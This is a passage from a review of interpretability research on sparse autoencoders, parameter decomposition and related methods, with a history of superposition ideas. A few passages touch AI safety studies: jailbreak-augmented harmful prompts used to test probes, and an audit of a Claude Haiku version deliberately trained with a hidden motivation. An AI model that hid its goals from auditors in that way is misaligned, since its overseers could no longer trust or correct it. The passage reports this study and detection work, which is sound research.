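This result is some evidence against their suspicion that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE representing learned features wrongly. If the SAE were mainly choosing the wrong latents or the wrong strengths, a better search should have helped. But the search could not change the dictionary's directions. For example, if a latent for "short" has absorbed part of the direction for "starts with S", even a better encoder can use only the distorted direction. Wrong directions could therefore still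 account for much of the nonlinear error.

The method for separating the causes works only if real features are arranged enough like SAE latents, which nobody can check directly. Engels and colleagues tested the method by treating an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations, because they knew exactly which directions these contained. They added noise to imitate either a dense component or errors introduced by the SAE, and their estimates followed the amount of noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise.

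### Weekdays on a circle

Some features may need more than one number to describe. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, because they would then be two separate features. A list of dog breeds would also be reducible, because only one breed applies at a time.

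The days of the week are their best-known candidate. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, the network places day d near the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

in a plane within the activation space. The two coordinates depend on each other, since every day has to lie on the circle.

Engels et al. found circular features using ordinary SAEs. A single SAE latent cannot represent a plane, so they expected an SAE to cover one with several latents that point in similar directions. They sorted GPT-2 latents into 1,000 groups by direction and examined what each group reconstructed. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

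The researchers also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 correctly even though it has the circle, so finding a circle doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

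The weekday circle challenges the idea that each latent is a separate feature, but it doesn't by itself explain a permanent error. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, can rebuild any point in a plane exactly, with at most two active at a time. The extra active latent leaves fewer for everything else. An SAE that could activate only one latent for the circle would have to place latents around it and use the nearest. On a continuous circle of radius 1, seven evenly spaced latents would leave an average squared error of about 0.065, and 14 would leave about 0.017. But if only the seven days occur, seven latents leave no error.

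It therefore matters whether the network uses the space between the days. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that Mistral's representation of Monday moved towards Sunday after "very early on" and towards Tuesday after "very late on", which they took as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this interpretation. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts to the clock times.

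They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and looked at which hour it predicted. Moving Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the circle.

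In two other tests, few activations fell between the days. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday, the activation usually stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues also examined activations on tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday. These at first looked widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift left seven clusters.

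These results suggest that an SAE could represent the weekdays with seven separate latents and lose only the information about how the days are arranged. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test colour or other continuous properties, where intermediate values are more likely to matter.

### Curved manifolds

A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. It looks flat up close, but a flat approximation gets worse with distance. A curve with curvature κ departs from its tangent line by about κs²/2 at a distance s from the point where they touch. An SAE with k active latents rebuilds each activation from at most k directions, so it can represent a curved shape exactly only if the shape fits into flat pieces of at most k dimensions. The weekday circle fits because it lies in a plane, but a surface that bends through hundreds of dimensions may not.

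In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could explain why some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. They made 150 artificial manifolds with between 4 and 16 dimensions and different amounts of curvature, and trained SAEs of five sizes on each. How fast the error fell as the dictionary grew depended mainly on the number of dimensions, which on its own explained 82% of the variation in that rate, compared with 9% for curvature. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained with the largest dictionary, at 51%, compared with 23% for the number of dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly.

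Researchers also measured the geometry of every layer in two Gemma 2 models and compared it with the errors of 844 public SAEs. A layer's number of dimensions and curvature together predicted how fast the error fell as dictionary size grew, even in blocks of layers left out of the fit. Predictions based only on a layer's depth did worse. Six layers had SAEs of enough different dictionary sizes to estimate a floor, the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Among those layers, the floor was higher where the curvature and number of dimensions were higher.

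The artificial manifolds show that curvature can cause an error that larger dictionaries remove only slowly. The evidence from Gemma is weaker because curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together across layers. Both could also be correlated with something else, such as a larger number of rare features. Zaher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the remaining error would persist in a dictionary of unlimited size.

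### How a few huge activations hide the error

Before comparing layers, Zaher and colleagues removed a few unusually long activation vectors, because these can dominate an average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed how badly such activations can distort the standard scores.

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, at a few tokens, often including the first. Early layers write them, and they help the model's attention heads by giving them a token to attend to when they have nothing useful to read. Because these values are so large, almost all the variance can lie along one direction, the first principal component or PC1. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the overall score is a weighted average:

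FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

Here FVU_content is the unexplained fraction of all the variance outside PC1. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) holds about 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance, but they missed 33% of the roughly 0.11% that lay outside PC1. The overall score therefore understated the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890.

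Massive activations also affect which latents seem important. Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and the SAE has to rebuild the point (6, 0). One latent along the axis can do this with an activity of 6. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it, each with an activity of 5, because their vertical parts cancel. Training a top-k SAE does not favor the single latent as long as there are spare places among the k. Removing either latent of the pair leaves (3, 4) or (3, −4), and the uncancelled vertical part damages the model's predictions. Each latent therefore looks very important, although the pair is an arbitrary way to represent one direction.

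Different training runs find different sets of such latents. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing them raised the model's loss. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Adding a small penalty on the size of the activities raised the share of top latents with a close match in GPT-2 from 6% to 95%. This penalty is lower for one latent with an activity of 6 than for two with activities of 5 each.

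Their main remedy removes PC1 before training and adds it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of matched top latents to between 73% and 99.5%. It also reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen, where the standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1 at tokens with massive activations. This supports the idea that dense directions cause some of the error, because an SAE that has to represent them with sparse latents has fewer left for other features. In the other models, the error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%. Massive activations therefore hide much of the error in some models but cause little of it in most.

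They are also unlikely to explain Engels, Smith and Tegmark's results. That study left out the first 200 tokens of each text and used the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, for which Delisle and Tan found the two scores typically within about 5% of each other. The distortion is much larger for some other public SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside PC1 was about twice the reported error. For Qwen Scope, it was nearly 100 times the reported error, but the gap almost disappeared when Delisle and Tan left out the longest activation vectors, as Qwen Scope's makers had done in training.

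Gao and colleagues had already seen signs of this problem in 2024. They noted in an appendix that the first token's activation in GPT-2 Small was more than ten times as long as other tokens' activations in most layers. SAEs reconstructed it unusually well by the normalised score, yet replacing it with the reconstruction damaged predictions unusually badly. Gao and colleagues linked this to attention. Their own scores were largely protected because they scaled every activation to the same length.

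### Error nodes

Researchers who trace circuits through latents can't simply leave the error out, because later layers read it along with everything else. They write each activation as an exact sum:

h = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + e

Here b is a constant vector, zᵢ is the activity of latent i and dᵢ is its direction. In an attribution graph, e becomes an error node. This node has outgoing arrows because researchers can calculate how the error affects later nodes, but no incoming arrows because they cannot explain how earlier latents produced it.

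Suppose the dictionary has no latent for Denmark in the example of a network that goes from Copenhagen to Denmark to "krone". The graph would show an error node contributing to "krone", so it would account for the full strength of the prediction but leave out the step that explains it. Error nodes also account for the influence on the output that Ameisen and colleagues could not trace back to the input tokens.

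Researchers add error nodes because their latents don't account for the whole computation. The nodes show where an explanation is incomplete and by how much, which a graph of latents alone would not. Shrinking them is harder. A linear map can predict much of the error from the activation, but this doesn't show where the error came from, since the activation already contains whatever the SAE missed. Engels, Smith and Tegmark therefore tried to predict the error in one layer of Gemma 2 9B from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. Each reconstruction explained only 6% to 10% of the total error, so most of an error node would still have no known source.

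## Do the remaining anomalies call for weights as the unit, or for no single unit?

Nested dictionaries reduced absorption, centring revived dead latents, and error nodes recorded what was missing, but all of these fixes kept the latent as the unit. In 2025, some researchers proposed dividing up the weights instead, while others stopped looking for one correct unit. The choice became more pressing when latents did worse than a much simpler method on a practical task, and when nearly random latents did almost as well as trained ones on the usual tests.

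### Latents against a simple probe

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if latents capture the concepts a model uses, they should help with some task outside interpretability. They tested this on detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on the activations can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a few latents should be less able to do this, so they expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

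They added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some harmful prompts. They made other prompts harmless by changing the request, for example by asking only for the number of words in a harmful text. The final test used new jailbreaks, new rewordings and prompts from different sources.

The linear probe was almost perfect even on this test, with an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of about 0.999. The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

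Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. The error therefore hurt performance on a practical task, so it matters even to someone who doesn't care whether latents are the network's true parts.

The result is weaker evidence about whether latents are the right unit. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even perfect latents would fail. Or the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly. Smith and colleagues could not tell which, and said they would not have changed direction on this result alone. But other groups had similar experiences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines matched SAEs even on tasks where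 SAEs had first looked promising. They recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that improvements kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. The DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority, and Sharkey thought its report was the final trigger for the second wave's crisis, after many anomalies had built up.

SAEs did help the DeepMind team in one way, by exposing a flaw in its data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers found one for question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Peng, Movva and colleagues draw on cases like this in *Position* to argue that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. A linear probe, by contrast, needs labelled examples, so someone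 must already have the concept in mind.

This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a tool, although Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws without them. It is a weaker defence of latents as the basic unit of a network, because a latent for question marks would have exposed the flaw in the data whether or not the network itself uses that latent's direction.

### Nearly random latents

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues asked whether the usual scores can show that an SAE has found a network's features. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

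When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, the ordinary top-k SAE, recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, top-k recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions belonged to the most frequent features. Conjecture's 2022 test had given near-perfect recovery, but it used only twice as many directions as dimensions, compared with 32 times as many here.

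They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near random values. One baseline kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same for the encoder. A third let the decoder directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on the standard scores:

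| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches mostly came from the third baseline, which could still learn a lot despite its random start. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any given direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The completely frozen versions were clearly worse at editing and at reconstruction, where they scored 0.58 and 0.60. But a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at predicting a concept from one latent in one comparison, at 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept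 by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and their results support that reading. But researchers had used the same scores as evidence that latents match features, and much of that evidence is now weaker.

### Splitting the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed a different unit, which they call a mechanism. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that must be faithful (they add up to the original weights), minimal (the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input) and simple (each uses little of the network's machinery).

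The network with two neurons from the start of this report shows why all three are necessary. French adds 2 to the first neuron and 1 to the second, while cooking adds 1 and 2. Written as a matrix, with a semicolon between the rows, the weights split into a French component and a cooking component:

[2 1; 1 2] = [2 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 2]

For a French article about trains, removing the cooking component changes nothing, because that component multiplies an input of zero. Splitting the matrix by neuron instead, into [2 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 2], is also faithful and simple, but then processing even the article about trains requires both components. Keeping the whole matrix as one component is faithful and minimal, but explains nothing.

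If the network also takes contracts as a third input, the split gains a third component. The SAE could reduce its penalty by representing a French recipe as a contract, but in the split, the contract component can't replace the other two because its input is zero for a recipe.

The best split still depends on the data. The same matrix also equals

[1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

On a French recipe, the second of these components outputs zero, so the first is enough. On a text that is only French or only about cooking, the network needs both components. If more than half of the relevant texts were French recipes, this split would use fewer components on average than the split into French and cooking. Parameter decomposition can therefore also favour combinations of features that often occur together.

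### How researchers test a component by removing it

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the k components that contributed most, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Braun and colleagues used this method to recover the known mechanisms of three toy models with a small error. But each component was as large as the whole network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings.

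Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with much smaller subcomponents. Each belongs to a single weight matrix, reads one direction from the matrix's input and writes one direction to its output. A small added network predicts an importance g for each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

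m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. The loss penalises changes in the network's output and also penalises high values of g, so a subcomponent should count as important only if the output really depends on it.

The random amounts matter because removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together can hide their effects. If two parts cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

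The two methods gave different results on a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The attribution-based version divided the network's output weights into about one component per function. The stochastic version found 50 subcomponents that always work together as one large component. The researchers blame the first result on a poor choice of k. But they had not been sure of the right answer beforehand, so even a toy model did not provide a clear standard for judging the methods.

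Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the method to GPT-2 Small and found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a four-layer language model except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They removed subcomponents at random and also used an adversarial search for the combination of removals that damages the output most. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and needed an average of 205 at each token.

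One example shows what the stricter test adds. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant layer-1 attention subcomponents from the model reduces this to 0.015, so they matter. But in a reduced version of the model containing only the parts identified as important, the same removal left the probability at about 1. In the adversarial version, the probability correctly fell to 0.021.

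### How far have researchers tested Sharkey's claims?

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey argued that parameter decomposition could resolve most of the second wave's anomalies, but only "in theory". Researchers have since tested some of his claims much more than others.

He first said that no mechanisms can be missing, because the components must add up to the original weights. This is true by construction. In the 2026 study, a leftover component held whatever the subcomponents had not captured. It held little, since removing it raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

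However, explaining the model's output on a particular text means using only the subcomponents that matter for it. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only those, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had reached that level after 8–12% of its training. The comparable figure for Gao and colleagues' SAE on GPT-4 was 10%, but that SAE replaced only one layer, and the models are so different that the comparison is rough. Parameter decomposition guarantees that the full list of components leaves nothing out, but a short explanation of one output still has some error.

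Removing the supposedly unimportant parts can also change the model's predictions. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the predictions differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions, and after 320 steps by 40.2. Some of this difference may be harmless, because an adversarial search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in circuits the model isn't using. The researchers don't know how robust a decomposition should be, but they suspect theirs isn't robust enough.

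The claim about splitting has the best support. An SAE can always add narrower latents, but if a weight component were split into narrow copies, their sum would be too large whenever random removal left several of them on. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey first tested this on a toy model with an extra layer that passes two numbers through unchanged. They allowed 20 subcomponents for that layer, and training used two. The 2026 study varied the number of subcomponents available in the language model by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of working transcoder latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

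A stable number of subcomponents is good evidence against endless splitting, but it doesn't show that each subcomponent does only one thing. Some subcomponents in the language model seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. The same anomaly first counted against neurons as the basic unit. The experiments also did not measure absorption, which would require something like the first-letter test.

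Sharkey's third claim was that features spread over several layers or attention heads are mechanisms whose weights span those layers or heads. For layers, the evidence comes mostly from toy models. In networks whose neurons were spread over two or three layers, the stochastic method found subcomponents in every layer for each function. But each subcomponent belonged to a single matrix, and the researchers could group them across layers because they already knew the right groups.

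For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a clustering algorithm that groups subcomponents that are important at the same tokens. One group responded to left angle brackets and included parts of the attention weights in layers 1 and 2. But the researchers rarely used the algorithm, and it cannot detect a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens. The method's basic unit is currently smaller than a layer, and units that span layers depend on clustering the subcomponents afterward.

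The results for attention heads are stronger. Researchers already knew that some heads attend mainly to the previous token. In layer 1, a single pair of subcomponents produced much of this behaviour in several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. This is direct evidence that a computation can extend over several heads, whereas earlier arguments for this were mostly theoretical. Both subcomponents were important on more than 96% of tokens, so the method can also represent a dense mechanism without splitting it into opposite halves.

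### Does the method work on larger models?

*Weights Read and Write Features* reports less favourable results for the adversarial method, from tests on single matrices from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model was given four texts that activated one component and one that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For components from the adversarial method, the model was right 37% of the time on GPT-2, 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen. For components from a rival method, the figures were 68%, 62% and 57%.

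The rival method's developers ran this comparison, and they applied the adversarial method to one matrix at a time rather than to a whole model. However, more favourable thresholds for deciding when a component was active did not help on the larger models. The results suggest that the success on a model of 67 million parameters may not carry over to larger ones without changes.

The rival method links each weight component to a feature in the activations. An encoder similar to an SAE's selects the active components, which are trained to reproduce the matrix's output. The method drops both the requirement that the components add up to the weights and the removal tests. Sharkey's first two claims depended on these requirements, so the method could again miss mechanisms, and its encoder might split or absorb features as an SAE does. By the paper's definition, even a transcoder counts as a parameter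 decomposition, which makes the boundary between the old unit and the new one less clear.

Practical evidence for weights as the unit is also limited. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method for training a small change to a model's weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed unrelated text more than the manual edit did. With 947 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the edit on both measures. The researchers had also picked a task that suited their method. Weight components haven't clearly met the DeepMind study's standard of beating a simple baseline either.

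### Choosing the unit to suit the task

Smith and colleagues doubt that a model has one true set of concepts. They think an approximate account could be good enough to debug a strange failure or detect deception. On this view, a researcher might use a linear probe for a known property, an SAE to explore an unfamiliar dataset, and weight components to edit a model. Leask and colleagues had already given similar advice about choosing dictionary sizes.

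Not all researchers who work on weights insist on a single true decomposition. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Sharkey whether the method relies on a correct decomposition already existing. Sharkey said he had not made up his mind. He thought that even for a network he had designed himself, the "true" explanation might just be the shortest and simplest one. The 2026 study likewise suggests basing how robust a decomposition must be on which removals researchers will want to make in practice.

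If the task determines the unit, some anomalies disappear. Base64 can be one feature or three depending on the question, so feature splitting is no longer a problem. Other anomalies remain, but as practical faults. A latent for harmful requests that misses some of them is a bad detector, whatever the network's real parts are, and reconstruction error matters when a probe needs the information in it.

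The drawback is that researchers need a task with a known answer to tell whether a unit works. They had labels for harmful prompts, but they may not know what to label in a model that hides its aims. Smith and colleagues also found it hard to draw general conclusions from success or failure on one task.

### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that has no dictionary. It uses three copies of a language model. The first stays fixed and supplies an activation. The second writes a description of the activation, and the third tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

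Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors who used the descriptions identified the motivation 12–15% of the time. Auditors with other interpretability tools, including SAEs, succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is the kind of practical advantage over a baseline that the DeepMind team had looked for, though most attempts still failed.

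This method has no latents, so it avoids feature splitting, feature absorption and dead latents, and a sentence can describe a combination of features as easily as a single one. But the training objective still rewards any text from which the third copy can rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true. Some descriptions include false details, such as a quotation about a white jacket that never appeared in the input. Researchers can check such details against the input, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way.

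The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. A description of an activation doesn't show which weights produced the activation or whether several layers computed it together. The method therefore avoids the anomalies about parts mainly by not dividing the network into parts. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with independent methods. Researchers who want to confirm a theme by removing something from the network and watching the output change still have to decide what to remove.

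## Did each change come from data, theory or toy models?

Researchers reached the new units by different routes, and the dates help show what prompted each change. The dates are approximate because people can notice something years before they treat it as a problem. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey traces the first polysemantic neurons in deep networks to Nguyen and colleagues in 2016, but credits Chris Olah with first stressing, in 2018, how much trouble they caused. He thinks Gabriel Goh was perhaps the first to write about superposition, in 2016, and that Olah and colleagues were probably the first to use it to explain polysemantic neurons, in 2018. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example of features that persist across layers, in the 12-layer language model BERT.

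| Anomaly | First sighting | First explanation | Decisive test | New tool | Years from sighting to tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | 2016 | Superposition, 2018 | Toy model, 2022 | SAE, 2022–23 | 6–7 |
| Splitting and absorption | 2023 | Coarse dictionaries, 2023; sparsity, 2024 | First-letter test and four-feature toy model, 2024 | Matryoshka SAE, 2025 | 2 |
| Dense latents | 2024 | Failed optimisation, 2024 | Removal of the dense subspace, 2025 | Signed latents, 2025 | 1 |
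| Features across layers | BERT, 2021 | Residual stream, 2021 | None for joint computation | Crosscoder, 2024 | 3 |
| Reconstruction error | 2023 | Several, from 2024 | None yet | None that removes it | Unresolved |
| Latent anomalies taken together | 2023–24 | Sparsity as the wrong goal, 2025 | None yet | Parameter decomposition, 2025 | About 2 |

The longest delay, about four years, came between explaining polysemantic neurons and testing the explanation. Researchers then tried the SAE within three months of the toy model. Later anomalies led to new tools faster, probably because they were easier to test, since researchers could retrain an SAE with a different dictionary size or penalty.

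### Ideas that already existed elsewhere

Neuroscientists call their version of polysemantic neurons mixed selectivity. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) reported that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) gave a reason to expect such mixing. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled cells in the prefrontal cortex, so if each cell served only one task, the monkey could learn just two or three tasks.

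Interpretability researchers rediscovered mixed neurons rather than learning about them from neuroscience. Sharkey calls this a "curious deviation" from a view already widely held in that field, where observations go back perhaps to 1998. But the view was less settled than this suggests. Fusi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that many experiments had reported mixed selectivity, and that only recent work had begun to show why it might matter. Neuroscientists had also considered the opposite idea, that there are "gnostic cells", which fire only for something very specific, such as one's grandmother. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the search for single-concept neurons in networks to this hypothesis.

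The neuroscientists' explanation also differs from superposition. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the benefits of mixed selectivity depend on neurons combining variables nonlinearly, but in the toy model of superposition, each hidden value is a weighted sum of features. Knowing about mixed selectivity would have prepared researchers for mixed neurons, but it would not have given them a reason to look for more features than neurons.

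Interpretability researchers took up sparse coding deliberately. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that learning a sparse code for natural images produces units much like the simple cells of the visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular angles. Conjecture's 2022 report cites this work. Elhage and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers use the idea in reverse. Neuroscientists usually think of the neurons as a sparse code for the input, whereas interpretability researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find a sparse code underlying the neurons' activity.

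Some later results were rediscoveries, including the success on artificial data that surprised Conjecture's researchers. In their report, they mention a textbook proof that minimising the same kind of penalty can recover sparse features, and a 2022 study in which autoencoders recovered such features under similar constraints.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gave researchers a limit on superposition. It studies when a long list of numbers, most of them zero, can survive being squeezed into a shorter one. If at most k of the n numbers are non-zero, recovering them requires a shorter list of length m, where

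m ≥ c · k · log(n/k)

and c is a constant. Elhage and colleagues applied this to their toy model. If each feature is active with probability p, about pn are active at once, and the condition becomes

m ≥ c · n · p · log(1/p)

If each feature is active a fixed fraction p of the time, the number of features that fit grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The limit is higher for rarer features because it is inversely proportional to p · log(1/p). This factor is about 0.23 when features are active 10% of the time and 0.007 when they are active 0.1% of the time, so the limit is about 33 times as high in the second case. The limit does not show how many features a network stores.

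Compressed sensing also led Bricken and colleagues to prefer the SAE to more powerful algorithms. Exact recovery is computationally intractable in general, so a network can't be doing it.

### Word senses and BERT

The closest precedent came from research on language. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which give each word a single vector however many meanings it has. They argued that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. For a word with two senses, the weights are simply the senses' shares of its occurrences:

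v ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v₂

If 300 of 400 occurrences of "tie" refer to clothing and the rest to drawn matches, the word's vector should be three-quarters of the clothing vector plus a quarter of the drawn-match vector.

Arora and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector for a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for those senses. They tested this by merging random pairs of words into made-up words whose two "senses" they knew. With ten pairs, the vectors that a standard embedding method learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, it was 0.77. To find the senses of real words, they used sparse coding to write every word vector as a sum of a few "atoms of discourse", chosen from about 2,000. One atom might stand for clothing and link "tie" to "shoe" and "jacket".

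Elhage and colleagues call this work on word embeddings the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. Goh extended the idea to other kinds of embedding. Research on polysemantic neurons proceeded separately, and researchers connected the two only later. The SAE was not entirely new either, since Bricken and colleagues note that Subramanian and colleagues had already applied one to word embeddings. However, the mixing in word vectors has a different cause. "Tie" gets a mixed vector because one spelling has several meanings, and this would happen even if the model had more than enough dimensions.

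Yun and colleagues, who included Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to transformers 18 months before the toy model. They reasoned that each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so they trained one dictionary on the activations of all 12 layers of BERT. One dictionary entry responded to every sense of "left" at the input, but by layer 4 it responded only to the verb, as in "he left". Its activity alone identified the verb with an F1 of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

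The strength of an entry's response changed smoothly from layer to layer, which Yun and colleagues took as a sign that later layers carry features forward. But they averaged the 1,000 strongest responses at each layer separately, so different tokens could produce the high values at different layers. The smooth curve therefore doesn't show that a feature persists for any one token, and it is compatible with Lawson and colleagues' 2024 finding that a latent is often active at only one layer for a given token.

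Bricken and colleagues cite the BERT study by Yun and colleagues, but they credit the toy model and Conjecture's report with prompting the work on dictionaries that followed. Yun and colleagues observed that BERT's individual dimensions were not meaningful, but they offered their dictionary method as a visualisation tool, not as the answer to a problem with neurons. Bricken and colleagues also call the BERT dictionary undercomplete, meaning it has fewer entries than dimensions, while Yun and colleagues say such dictionaries typically have more.

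### Adam Shai's objections

Sharkey argues that the field's first crisis came from failing to adopt ideas that neuroscience already had. He suggested that interpretability researchers may have overlooked a 2013 study by Sussillo and Barak because it was close to neuroscience. Adam Shai, the commenter who questioned whether parameter decomposition was new, replied that the study's methods work only on recurrent networks and probably could not have been applied to the image classifiers people were studying. Sharkey accepted this.

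Shai also questioned the value of the borrowed ideas. Sharkey blamed computational neuroscience's slow progress on the difficulty of experimenting on brains. Shai thought the field also lacked the right framework, and offered as weak evidence that the same approach has brought only limited progress on intelligent systems that researchers have been able to experiment on easily for several years. If Shai is right, faster borrowing might only have brought researchers to the problems with latents sooner. Sharkey expects current ideas to be closer to the right framework than Shai does, but he also doubts that knowing more neuroscience would have saved interpretability researchers a huge amount of time.

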